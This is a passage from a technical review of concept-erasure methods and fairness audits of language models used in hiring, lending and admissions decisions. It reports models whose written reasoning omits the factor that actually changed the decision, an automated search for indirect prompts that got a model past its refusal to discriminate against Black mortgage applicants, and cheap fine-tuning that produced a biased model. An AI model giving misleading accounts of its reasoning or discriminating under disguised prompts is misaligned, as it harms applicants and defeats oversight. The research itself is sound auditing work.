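The ranking also depends on how one measures erasure. Saillenfest and Lemberger also calculated description length, which reflects how hard the attribute is for a probe to learn. By this measure, FaRM hid gender better than LEOPARD on Bias in Bios, even though probes eventually predicted gender more accurately from FaRM's output, at 58.8 per cent.

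These results came from the standard neural network in a popular software library, which has one hidden layer by default. Akbari and colleagues test each representation with ten probes and report the result from the most accurate one. Three of the probes are neural networks with two hidden layers, and seven are support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that can draw complex boundaries between groups.

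Earlier erasers looked much worse against these probes. On frozen BERT vectors, the best earlier method tested still left gender accuracy in Bias in Bios 8 points above the majority rate. For dialect, the gap was 9 points on the sentiment data and 12 on the mention data. When BERT had been trained further on the useful task, the gaps were 12 to 14 points. Akbari and colleagues' tests included KRaM, which had come within 3 points of the majority rate on frozen vectors in the earlier comparison. Saillenfest and Lemberger had written their own version of KRaM, so the probes may not explain the whole difference.

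### Obliviator and the cost of the last few points

Akbari and colleagues' own eraser, Obliviator, works in rounds of two steps. First, it trains a small network to transform the vectors so that their statistical dependence on gender, measured by HSIC, falls while their dependence on the original vectors stays high. Then it finds functions of the network's output that still vary with the original content but do not correlate with gender. The values of these functions become the input to the next round. A supervised version also uses the profession labels to determine what to preserve.

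Obliviator brought all ten probes close to the majority rate on every dataset. A single network without the repeated rounds stopped improving before it reached that level. Erasure slowed as accuracy approached the majority rate. On frozen BERT vectors, without profession labels, reducing accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4 to 70 per cent took 22 seconds, while going from 60 per cent to the majority rate took more than five minutes. When BERT had received extra training on professions, the whole process took over an hour.

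Obliviator also removed much of the useful information. Simai and colleagues, who compared it with their own method, found that at a gender accuracy of about 56 per cent, profession accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to about 56 per cent with the unsupervised version and about 61 per cent with the supervised version.

Erasing gender reduced profession accuracy more in some language models than in others. Akbari and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2, a 2019 model similar in size to BERT, and on two newer models, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. GPT-2 gave similar results to BERT, but the newer models lost less profession accuracy. With DeepSeek and the supervised version, profession accuracy declined only mildly as gender accuracy approached the majority rate. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and not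 necessarily a fixed link in the real world. If they are right, erasing gender should reduce profession accuracy less as models improve.

### Keeping more while erasing as much

Simai and colleagues achieved the best published trade-off on this benchmark, using the encoder and decoder described earlier. On BERT, profession accuracy was about 74 per cent when gender accuracy was about 56 per cent. This profession accuracy is 13 points higher than supervised Obliviator's, although their method uses no profession labels.

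They attribute the improvement to using reconstruction rather than HSIC to decide what to preserve. HSIC is good for testing whether any dependence exists, but it is a poor measure of how much information a vector holds. For example, multiplying every number in a vector by a small constant loses no information but can bring HSIC close to zero. An eraser that maximises HSIC may therefore keep whatever its kernel measures well, while one that has to reconstruct the original must keep everything except gender.

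*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) first predicts the gender of the person in each biography and then applies a transformation fitted to that gender, so that men's and women's vectors end up with nearly the same bell-shaped distribution. Afterwards, profession accuracy was 70.2 per cent, and gender probes were about as accurate as always guessing the more common gender. On DIAL, sentiment accuracy was slightly lower than with FaRM or KRaM.

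| Eraser, on BERT vectors from Bias in Bios | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| MUtE | about 54 | 70.2 | Saillenfest |
| Obliviator, unsupervised | about 56 | about 56 | Simai and colleagues |
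| Obliviator, supervised | about 56 | about 61 | Simai and colleagues |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56 | about 74 | Simai and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Simai and colleagues used a probe with five hidden layers and took the highest accuracy from three attempts, so it is harder for an eraser to hold accuracy to 56 per cent in their test than to reach the same figure in the LEOPARD row. They also trained each eraser five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so all their rows slightly overstate how well the erasers perform.

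Their results for other models only partly support the idea that erasure reduces profession accuracy less as models improve. On DeepSeek, profession accuracy fell from about 85 per cent to 76, with gender accuracy at 57 per cent. Its final profession accuracy was higher than BERT's, but the drop was slightly larger. On Llama, profession accuracy fell only from 83 per cent to about 81, but gender accuracy was still 63 per cent, so the erasure was far from complete. None of these models has more than about 7 billion weights, and the trade-off in the much larger models of late 2026 is unknown.

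Accuracy on one task can also hide damage to other information. Saillenfest used the same transformations to turn the vectors of men's biographies into women's and vice versa, then had another model convert the vectors back into text. One biography described a man with a degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. The new version correctly used "she" and "her", but it moved Mercyhurst to South Carolina and said the doctorate came from an "Eric University" in Pennsylvania. Testing only whether a probe can predict profession would probably not reveal these errors, which an employer would notice.

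Some of this damage comes from converting the vectors to text. On a standard measure of word overlap with a correctly rewritten biography, the converter's output scored 79 out of 100 even when it started from that biography's own vector. The output scored 33 after MUtE's edit and 61 after a simpler edit that shifted each vector by the difference between the group means. But with the simpler edit, only 46 per cent of the gendered words in the output matched the new gender, compared with 85 per cent for MUtE.

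### When the attribute and the task overlap

In most of these experiments, the experimenter has data in which the attribute and the task are only loosely related. Akbari and colleagues also tested erasure when the two are more strongly related, using sets of tweets about happy and sad feelings. From one set to the next, a larger share of the happy tweets were in African-American English and a larger share of the sad ones in Standard American English. For each set, they erased dialect until probes identified it 55 per cent of the time.

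With an even split, sentiment accuracy barely fell, from 75.4 to 74.5 per cent. When 80 per cent of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80 per cent of the sad ones in Standard American English, accuracy fell from 72.4 to 57.8 per cent. Akbari and colleagues attribute this drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how strongly dialect and the vectors depend on each other. Even a perfect estimate would leave some loss because dialect and mood overlap. In the skewed set, a tweet's dialect can be guessed from its mood with 80 per cent accuracy, so hiding the dialect also hides much of the mood.

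An employer's past applications are probably skewed in this way. Rebalancing the data before fitting the eraser should help if the employer knows which qualifications to balance.

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

A probe may fail to find information that is still present. When Akbari and colleagues tested a single-step eraser, their neural networks did no better than chance at predicting gender, but an SVM predicted it correctly about 80 per cent of the time. After they compressed the same vectors into fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM. The gender information had remained after erasure, but in a form that was hard for those networks to learn.

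Simai and colleagues give another example, using vectors that encode whether a text is toxic (insulting or abusive). They edited the vectors so that those for toxic and harmless texts had the same means and covariances, which reduced a newly trained probe's accuracy from 86.8 to 71.3 per cent. They then reversed the edit with a formula and trained another probe, which reached 84.9 per cent. Reversing an edit cannot add information, so the edited vectors still contained information about toxicity that the probe trained on them had missed.

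It helps to use several kinds of probe, because one can recover more than another. On the DIAL mention data, where guessing is right half the time, a neural network identified dialect in Simai and colleagues' erased vectors 52.9 per cent of the time. A much simpler method, which looks up the most similar tweets and copies their label, reached 57.3 per cent. On Bias in Bios, three alternative probes stayed within about 3 percentage points of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

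Simai and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require training a probe. They calculated the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between erased vectors and dialect labels, then recalculated it after each of 500 shuffles of the labels. If the real value is higher than almost all the shuffled ones, the vectors and labels are probably related. They repeated this on 20 separate samples, using a threshold at which about one in 20 would show a relationship by chance. With 1,000 tweets per sample, none of the 20 showed a relationship. With 5,000 tweets, 13 did on the mention data and 10 on the sentiment data. The erasure reduced the dependence at least 67-fold, but some remained, and a large employer or a model in training would have enough data to detect it.

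Published fairness scores can also reveal leftover information. Saillenfest trained a classifier to predict professions from the erased biographies and compared how often it assigned men and women to each profession. Summed over all 28 professions, the differences fell from 0.57 before erasure to 0.39 after. If gender were unreadable, the sum would be close to zero. With two groups of equal size, a total difference of S lets someone who sees only the predicted profession guess gender correctly with probability ½ + S/4, which here is about 60 per cent. Because the groups in Bias in Bios are slightly unequal, the true figure could be lower, but not below about 56 per cent. The classifier used only the erased vectors, so gender must be at least that readable from them, even though probe accuracy had dropped to about 54 per cent.

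Akbari and colleagues report an average difference of 0.0147 per profession after Obliviator's erasure on BERT vectors. By the same arithmetic, this adds up to 0.41 and again implies that one could guess gender correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Either they measured the difference before the erasure was complete, or their ten probes missed something that an ordinary profession classifier picked up.

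Erasure did make these classifiers fairer. Another common measure compares how often a classifier recognises men and women who actually belong to a profession. Obliviator reduced the typical gap from 16 percentage points to 5. But Simai and colleagues caution that erasure does not guarantee fairness, and that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

A successful probe is also limited evidence that a model uses the information in its decision, since a model may hold information that it never uses. Finding out requires changing the information and seeing whether the decision changes.

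### From saved vectors to a working model

In the standard experiment, researchers train a new profession classifier on the erased vectors, so it can adapt to whatever the eraser produces. For example, Simai and colleagues' encoder replaces BERT's 768 numbers with 512 entirely different ones, which the later layers of a language model could not use.

Simai and colleagues also trained a gender classifier and a profession classifier on the original vectors, froze both, and then converted women's vectors into men's. Their nonlinear method and a plain shift by the difference in means did about equally well. With either method, the gender classifier labelled the converted vectors as men's more than 99 per cent of the time. On BERT, both left profession accuracy at about 78 per cent, and on Llama and DeepSeek the plain shift preserved slightly more accuracy. The nonlinear method left slightly smaller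 differences between men and women in how often the profession classifier was correct. The plain shift was therefore nearly enough for an existing, frozen classifier, though newly trained probes might still have found a difference between the methods.

Of these experiments, the tests on text generation come closest to using a working language model. Simai and colleagues inserted their encoder and decoder into Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to make its continuations of offensive prompts less toxic. They edited only the final layer, because attention to unedited tokens in later layers partly undoes an edit made in an earlier one.

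Replacing the whole activation with the decoder's output at every step ruined the text. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing anything had the same effect, so the damage came from reconstruction errors. A larger encoder, with 2,048 numbers instead of 512, reduced perplexity to 10.9. Adding only the intended change to the original activation, which is steering rather than erasure, kept perplexity at 3.8 and cut the toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074.

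They ran a similar test on gender, in which Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, continued biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Replacing the activation with a version for the opposite gender made the model favour words of the new gender in 99.2 per cent of cases. Newly trained probes still identified the original gender 63.3 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before the edit. Profession accuracy fell from 56.2 to 49.5 per cent. After three simpler edits, such as shifting by the difference in means, probes identified the original gender 89 to 99 per cent of the time, more often than before any edit. An edit can therefore change what a model writes while the original attribute remains clearly detectable in its activations.

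Both tests measured the words in a continuation, not a decision about a person. Both also pushed the model towards one value of a concept, whereas an employer would want the model to ignore the concept. No one appears to have tested whether nonlinear erasure would equalise the interview recommendations of a language model that reads whole résumés. The edit would have to leave the model able to write a usable answer, which full replacement did not reliably do. It would also have to hide the attribute across all the tokens together, which no probe of a single saved vector can check.

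## Audits of models told or trained to be fair

Auditors compare a model's decisions about matched people, because probing its saved vectors cannot establish how it treats applicants. In most audits, they leave the model as its developer trained it, though they sometimes add an anti-bias instruction. Employers and lenders usually get models in this form, so these audits are the main evidence on how much training and instructions can reduce bias without editing.

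### An early success for instructions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested the company's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. They worded every question so that "yes" was the better answer for the person concerned, and varied only the person's age, gender and race.

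Their discrimination score measures how far a person's group shifts the odds of a yes. They took the model's probability p of answering "yes" and converted it to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A group's score is its average difference in log-odds from a reference group, 60-year-old white men. A score of zero means equal treatment, while a score of 0.15 would raise a 50 per cent chance of approval to about 54 per cent, or a 90 per cent chance to about 91. Because the score is based on probabilities, it reflects even a slight preference that changes no decisions.

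Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured people over 60. The team then added instructions to the prompt. In some, they told the model that it was really important not to discriminate, repeating "really" several times. In others, they told it that discrimination was illegal. In a longer one, they explained that a technical problem had forced the user to include the person's full profile, and asked the model to decide as if all the protected characteristics had been removed. In others, they asked the model to think aloud and avoid stereotypes.

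The best two instructions reduced the score to about 0.15, and the resulting decisions still had a correlation of about 92 per cent with the original ones. The correlation matters because a model could score zero by saying yes to everyone, whereas Claude 2.0 still separated strong cases from weak ones much as before. In 2023 this was the strongest evidence that a few sentences could achieve most of what an employer would want.

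The test was still favourable because the scenarios were short and many stated the person's race and gender openly, which made the information to ignore easy to identify. Karvonen and Marks later found that instructions of this kind could fail once the prompt included realistic details about a company. A high correlation with the original decisions also does not rule out a change that affects everyone. If an instruction lowered every applicant's chance of approval by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect, but fewer people would get loans.

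### Asking for fairness and asking for reasons

A hiring audit showed a change of that kind. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked seven models to act as hiring managers. The paper grew out of a 2024 master's thesis, so the models are old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model read 120 real résumés from 24 fields. The researchers gave every résumé either a typically male or female name, or a neutral name followed by pronouns such as "she/her". In separate queries, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them.

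With no mitigation, the models were on average about 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered women slightly less pay. The researchers then tried two additions to the prompt, separately and together. The first was a request that the model give a reason for its answer. The second was a statement that the company valued diversity, equity and inclusion, and that the model therefore had to judge every candidate fairly.

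Neither addition worked consistently, and the fairness statement sometimes increased the disparity. When GPT-3.5 read neutral names with pronouns, its hiring rates did not differ significantly until the prompt included the statement (p = 0.26 without it, p < 10⁻⁸⁰ with it). The wording may be partly responsible, since a model could take "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a reason to prefer some groups, whereas the longer instruction given to Claude 2.0 described the decision it should imitate.

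Asking for reasons also made the models stricter, cutting hiring by 15 per cent with gendered names and 26 per cent with pronouns. When the prompt already included the fairness statement, the cuts were 40 and 34 per cent respectively. An employer who added such a request to make screening fairer would also reject many more people.

Gerszberg and colleagues define bias as one minus a p-value. This measure is cruder than the discrimination score because it depends on the number of queries and the overall hiring rate as well as on the size of the gap between men and women. A prompt can therefore look better or worse even if that gap barely changes. The result for GPT-3.5 is too extreme for this to explain, but smaller changes in the measure mean little.

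Models can also write a decision rule for someone else to apply. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini to write short programs that make decisions such as assessing a borrower's credit risk. One prompt explained what protected attributes are, named sex as one, and listed sex among the attributes the program could use. The researchers classed a program as biased if changing the protected attribute changed the result for more than about a tenth of people. Biased programs remained common even after they tried worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a group of models that checked and revised the code. A reviewer can, however, find and delete the line of a program that uses sex, which is not possible when a language model makes the decision itself.

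### Cues that survive anonymisation

*Small Changes, Big Impact* tests what models can still infer from a résumé without names or pronouns. The researchers wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore, then added a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They varied these details to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders, and kept the qualifications identical across versions. One version might list Mandarin and Hokkien, and another Malay and mosque volunteering.

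The 18 models tested could identify the intended group almost every time. They scored between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender on F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. When the researchers removed categories one at a time, Google's Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone but needed several weaker clues to identify gender. Its F1 score for gender was 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

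The same details affected the outcomes. Models scored each résumé out of 100, and every version for a given job should have tied for first place. On average, however, a group had a résumé among the top scorers for only about 30 per cent of jobs. Résumés suggesting Chinese or white candidates generally ranked above those suggesting Malay or Indian candidates. Some of this difference could reflect skills, since belonging to a robotics club can indicate technical interest. But the ordering was similar in a smaller test where the résumés differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version won most often with all four models tested, although no advertisement asked for a particular language.

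Asking models for reasons did not reliably help here either. In head-to-head comparisons, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was 6.5 percentage points without reasons and 7.2 with them. Some models improved and others got worse, with no consistent direction in statistical tests.

The study compares prompts with and without a request for reasons, and does not measure the effect of telling models to ignore ethnicity. That instruction would be harder to follow here than in the Claude 2.0 scenarios, where a model can disregard a line that gives someone's race. To disregard what Mandarin suggests about race, a model has to recognize the connection and then decide whether Mandarin might also be useful in the job. Erasure involves the same ambiguity, but the person fitting the edit has to resolve it in advance by choosing which résumés to compare.

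### Factors that nobody named

Race and gender are obvious factors to test, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looks for factors that an auditor may not have considered and that the model does not mention. First, a language model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might affect a decision. It then writes pairs of applications that differ in one of those features. The model under test decides on both applications and writes out its reasoning.

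A feature counts as an unmentioned bias if it meets two conditions. First, decisions change in one direction significantly more often than in the other, after a correction for the number of features tested. Second, the reasoning cites the feature in at most 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair.

They applied this to seven models and three tasks: hiring, lending and university admissions. The search again found gender and race, although no one had specified them. All the unmentioned gender effects favoured women, and all the unmentioned race effects favoured minorities. The search also found factors that earlier audits had not covered. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, interviewed candidates with better Spanish 4 percentage points more often, although the job description did not mention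 languages. Google's Gemma 3 models approved more loans when the application used a formal tone or suggested good English. These effects were between 2 and 5 points.

The written reasoning could be misleading. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications that differed only in the sentence about religion, Claude described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one case and as outweighed by other strengths in the other. Across pairs where religion changed the decision, the reasoning cited religion only 12 per cent of the time.

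To check the method, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or penalise a feature without saying so. The method detected 34 of 40 such biases and always identified the direction correctly. Its main weakness is that it can test only the features that the proposing model suggests, and a second language model may miss the same features as the first.

An instruction that lists factors to ignore does not cover those its author had not thought of. The one that Nguyen and Tan use names race, gender and religion, so it would not cover Spanish or a formal tone. A broader instruction, such as "consider only what affects the applicant's ability to repay", covers every irrelevant factor in principle, but the model still has to work out which factors are irrelevant. A model that rates formal writers as more trustworthy may well treat formality as evidence that they will repay.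 Asking the model to review its reasoning for prejudice can also miss factors. In the example above, Claude's reasoning discussed only debt and creditworthiness, so a review would find no mention of religion to correct.

Like an instruction, an edit can only target a factor that someone has identified, so an automated search helps with both remedies. Once Arcuschin and colleagues have flagged Spanish as a factor, an employer can name it in the prompt, and someone editing the model could use the paired applications to find a concept direction. Their audit only detects factors, so it does not show which remedy would work better. People must also still judge whether a factor should be removed. A bank has little reason to reward formal writing, for example, but a firm hiring a press officer might.

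### Equal decisions with a racial difference inside

All these audits find unequal decisions, but the mortgage experiment by Tripathy and Buckmann begins with a model that passes such an audit. They gave Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The model could answer only "approve" or "deny".

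The model approved 27.3 per cent of the white-named applications and 27.1 per cent of the Black-named ones. The decision differed in 22 pairs, of which 12 favoured the white name and 10 the Black name, a split that chance would easily produce. The model's confidence in its decisions also did not differ meaningfully between the two groups. Approval rates rose with credit scores, so the model was using the financial details.

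The researchers then measured, at each layer, the average difference between the Black-named and white-named applications' activations at the last token. The length of this difference rose from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

The activations themselves also get larger, so this growth is smaller in relative terms. The difference was about 1 per cent of the size of a typical activation both at layer 24, halfway through the model, and at layer 46, near the end. If the model had no use for the difference, one might expect it to fade over those layers.

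To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers took 100 pairs and added up to 40 times the average difference to the activations at one layer. The model had originally approved 32 of the white-named applications. Shifting their activations towards the Black average by the largest multiple at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of these approvals into denials. The same shift had little effect in the early or late layers.

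The effect was strongly one-sided. Pushing rejected Black-named applications towards the white average rarely produced approvals, which suggests that the racial difference did not work like an extra term in a credit score. Nor can the effect be explained solely by large disturbances causing denials in a model that denies most applications anyway, because pushing approved Black-named applications towards the white average changed far fewer decisions. The direction of the push therefore mattered as well as its size.

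Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B showed the opposite asymmetry. Its decisions were also equal across the two sets of names, but steering changed them mainly for Black-named applications, and the sensitive layers came later. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the equal approval rates. It is also evidence against the explanation that all models learned the same prejudice about borrowers from similar text and then learned to suppress it. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that training for fairness leaves a different pattern of suppression in each model.

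A third model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave no clear result. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model put less than half its probability on the two permitted answers, so steering had disrupted its ability to answer.

### How much a forty-fold push can prove

The experiment made the difference between names forty times its usual size, which no applicant's name would do. At layer 24, the natural difference is about 1 per cent of an activation's size, so the enlarged difference is about 40 per cent. The experiment shows that the later layers can respond to a change in this direction, but in the ordinary audit, where the difference had its natural size, almost no decisions changed.

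One of two further tests of whether the difference is just noise was a placebo test, which repeated the procedure with pairs in which both names were white or both were Black. The average difference was much smaller, and applying it to the model changed far fewer approvals. The internal gap therefore depends on race, or on something else that separates the two sets of names, and not just on swapping one name for another. But the placebo vector was shorter and was multiplied by the same numbers, so the placebo pushes were also weaker. A stricter placebo would use vectors of equal length.

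In the second test, they took the racial difference from the late layers, where steering had no effect, and added it at layer 24. Adding ten times the difference from layer 46 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They conclude that the late layers still hold information that could affect a decision, even though the model no longer responds to it there. This seems right, but comparing the multiples is misleading because the difference at layer 46 is longer than the one at layer 24. Adding ten times the layer 46 difference is therefore not necessarily a smaller change than adding forty times the layer 24 difference.

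A more practical test used ordinary text. The researchers had another model, Gemma 4 31B, search for prompts that would lower approvals for Black-named applicants while keeping approvals for white-named applicants roughly steady. Gemma-3 refuses a direct request to reject Black applicants, so the search had to find indirect wording. The researchers ran it four times and tested each winning prompt on 500 new pairs.

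| What the winning prompt asked the model to favour | White-named approved (%) | Black-named approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility, judged partly by name and region | 37.6 | 10.0 |
| A good fit between name, location and typical residents | 24.4 | 2.8 |
| An established professional background | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| Applicants who seem familiar and typical | 19.6 | 17.8 |

The two largest gaps came from prompts that told the model to consider the applicant's name. These results show that the model will discriminate if the request sounds respectable, because it fails to recognise the disguised instruction. The third prompt is more worrying because it halved the approval rate for Black applicants relative to white ones without mentioning names. A lender could write a similar prompt without intending to discriminate. The fourth prompt produced a gap of less than 2 points, so vague wording does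 not always have this effect.

The researchers also retrained 5,888 of the model's 12 billion weights on 500 pairs, for less than a dollar, after which the model consistently favoured white-named applicants. This is weaker evidence of a hidden bias, because they trained the model specifically to reject Black-named applicants, and any model that can tell the names apart could probably learn to do that.

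These experiments support the claim that a model can make equal decisions under one prompt and still use race under another. They do not show that Gemma-3 discriminates against mortgage applicants in ordinary use. They also do not show that an edit would prevent the problem, because nobody retried the hostile prompts after erasing the racial difference.

Such an edit might also be hard to target. The researchers searched for race with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into thousands of simpler features, but found no individual features that clearly represented it. Race may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

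### Steering within the normal range

An auditor can avoid using huge multiples of a steering vector by staying within the range that ordinary text produces in the model. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) find a gender direction from sentences that the model associates more or less strongly with men or women. They scale it so that −1 and +1 mark the two ends of the range found in those sentences. Then they take an application with no stated gender, set the model's representation of it to the neutral point and shift it step by step towards each end. The audit score is the average change in the model's output per unit of movement.

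They compared this with ordinary paired audits on four tasks: criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. Both methods found little bias on admissions and medicine, so steering does not make every task look biased. The methods often disagreed on criminal trials and credit scoring. For example, changing only the stated gender of loan applicants changed Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of bad credit by less than 1 percentage point, while steering towards the feminine end lowered them by about 5 points.

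Such a gap could mean that the paired audit missed something, or that steering creates effects that real applications never would. To test this, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with names that American parents give almost only to girls or almost only to boys. If steering had exposed a real sensitivity, these strong cues should produce a larger gap than the stated gender did.

| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
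|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

The first two columns of figures give the difference in bad-credit predictions, women minus men, in percentage points. The last column gives the change per unit of steering towards the feminine end. Steering across the full range would double that change, so the sizes are only roughly comparable across columns.

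For three of the four models, using strongly gendered names brought the paired audit's results closer to those from steering. In Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, these names reversed the direction of the gap found with the plain label. Qwen2.5 showed little difference between methods. The gap also shrank quickly when the audit included less distinctive names. For Llama-3.1, it fell from 4.3 points to 1.3 once names that were about 90 per cent one gender were allowed. Many applicants' names would therefore not trigger the full effect, but some would, even without anyone changing the model's internals.

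Steering also had less effect than inserting names on how much financial details influenced the credit predictions. The researchers estimated the share of variation in the predictions explained by each detail, such as credit history or length of employment. Steering changed the shares for the main details by no more than 0.01, while inserting names changed one by 0.07. This makes it less likely that the gender direction was altering how the model assessed an applicant's finances.

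The results for race are harder to interpret. In the trial task, the only evidence against a defendant was something they had said, in either African American or mainstream American English. The researchers derived a race direction from a separate set of sentences in the two dialects. Steering Saul-7B, a legal model, towards the African American end raised convictions by about 20 points per unit. Using a direction from texts in which people wrote about their racial identity raised them by less than 5 points per unit. Yet the model convicted defendants simply described as Black about 15 points less often than those described as white.

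A dialect direction may capture informality or education as well as race, which could explain part of the disagreement. Another possible explanation is that training has taught models to be lenient when the prompt states a protected attribute, but not when they have to infer it. The audits only partly support this explanation. Claude 2.0 favoured non-white people when the prompt stated their race, and the Singapore models favoured Chinese and white candidates when race could be inferred only from hobbies and languages. But Arcuschin and colleagues found that models favoured minorities even when only a name indicated race.

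If explicit labels make a model cautious in a special way, an audit that swaps labels mostly measures that caution. An auditor who cannot inspect the model's internals can partly correct for this by using stronger and less direct cues, such as highly gendered names or a combination of several hobbies and languages.

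## Experiments that compare instructions and edits on the same decision

To find out whether an edit reduces bias more than an instruction does, researchers have to try both on the same model and the same applications, because finding bias in an instructed model doesn't show that an edit would do better. Nguyen and Tan made this comparison with two small models, and Karvonen and Marks with four larger ones. Both pairs favour editing, but they disagree about whether an edit prepared for one kind of prompt works on another. Neither pair tried every combination of edits and instructions.

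### Small models and short applications

Nguyen and Tan tested Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct on short applications they generated for 20 American universities and 40 jobs. Each university application gives the applicant's grade average and the number of campus clubs and strong recommendation letters. Each job application gives years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals. The only hint of race is the applicant's first name, which comes from one of four lists of 100 names, one each for Asian, Black, Latino and white people. The model answers yes or no to each application.

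To measure bias, the researchers compare the decisions on one set of qualifications under a name from each of the four groups. They count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, take the standard deviation σ of the four decisions, and average it over all N sets of qualifications:

BiasScore = (100/N) × Σᵢ σ{D(qᵢ, r) : r = Asian, Black, Latino, white}

D(qᵢ, r) is the decision on qualifications qᵢ under a name from group r. The standard deviation is 0 if all four decisions agree, 0.433 if one differs, and 0.5 if they split two against two, so the score runs from 0 to 50. Gemma started with a score of 13.54 in admissions, so the name changed at least one decision for between 27 and 31 per cent of the sets of qualifications. Changes in opposite directions cancel in a comparison of average rates but not in this score. However, the score also includes a model's reactions to particular names, as well as to race.

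For the edit, the researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that finds the part of an activation carrying a concept by swapping it between inputs. Suppose one application describes a strong student called Scott and another a weak student called Deandre. The researchers first give the model Scott's application with the name changed to Deandre, and record the answer. Then they run Scott's original application, but at one layer they replace part of the activation with the matching part from Deandre's application:

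h′ = (part of Scott's activation outside S) + (part of Deandre's activation inside S)

S is a candidate subspace, a set of directions that might encode race. If the swap gives the same answer as changing the name did, then S carried the effect of the name without the effect of Deandre's weak grades. Training adjusts S to make this happen as often as possible. The best subspaces for Gemma were at the last token, at layer 10 for admissions and layer 12 for hiring, and swapping them gave this answer about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for LLaMA's best subspace. Gemma's subspace had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, and LLaMA's had 1,000 of 3,072.

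Nguyen and Tan then tried two edits. Averaging replaces each applicant's content inside the subspace with the batch average. Projection deletes the content instead. The table gives the BiasScore under each remedy, with the percentage of all applicants the model accepted in brackets.

| Remedy | Gemma, admissions | Gemma, hiring | LLaMA, admissions | LLaMA, hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 (55) | 8.55 (64) | 14.20 (52) | 26.79 (69) |
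| Instruction not to discriminate | 19.60 (30) | 20.34 (44) | 0.87 (99) | 1.79 (99) |
| Same, adding that it is illegal and unethical | 23.07 (42) | 20.63 (28) | 0.05 (100) | 1.30 (99) |
| Instruction that ignoring demographics is "very important" | 5.49 (4) | 0.00 (0) | 0.00 (100) | 0.60 (100) |
| Statement against affirmative action | 0.00 (0) | 0.00 (0) | 16.52 (80) | 0.65 (100) |
| Averaging the race subspace | 5.75 (60) | 5.31 (67) | 9.58 (53) | 37.84 (57) |
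| Projecting out the race subspace | 2.60 (63) | 0.00 (0) | 9.48 (40) | 0.00 (0) |

No instruction produced a model that was both fairer and usable. Two instructions raised Gemma's bias score, and the others made it reject almost everyone, which brings the score to zero without making the model fairer. With the instructions, LLaMA usually accepted almost everyone.

These failures probably have more to do with the models being small than with instructions themselves. Nguyen and Tan report that both models were extremely sensitive to wording, and that they had to adjust the original prompts until a model neither accepted nor rejected everyone but still treated the groups differently. Adding any sentence could disrupt that behavior. Testing an irrelevant sentence of the same length as a control would have shown how much of the change came from the request for fairness.

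Averaging worked better for Gemma. In admissions, it cut the score by more than half and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups from 12 points to 5. It also reversed the order, so that Black applicants did best and white applicants worst. Projection lowered the admissions score further, to 2.60, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone. Deleting 500 random dimensions made Gemma reject everyone in both tasks. Removing a quarter of an activation is risky whatever that quarter contains, whereas averaging keeps the input to later layers closer to normal.

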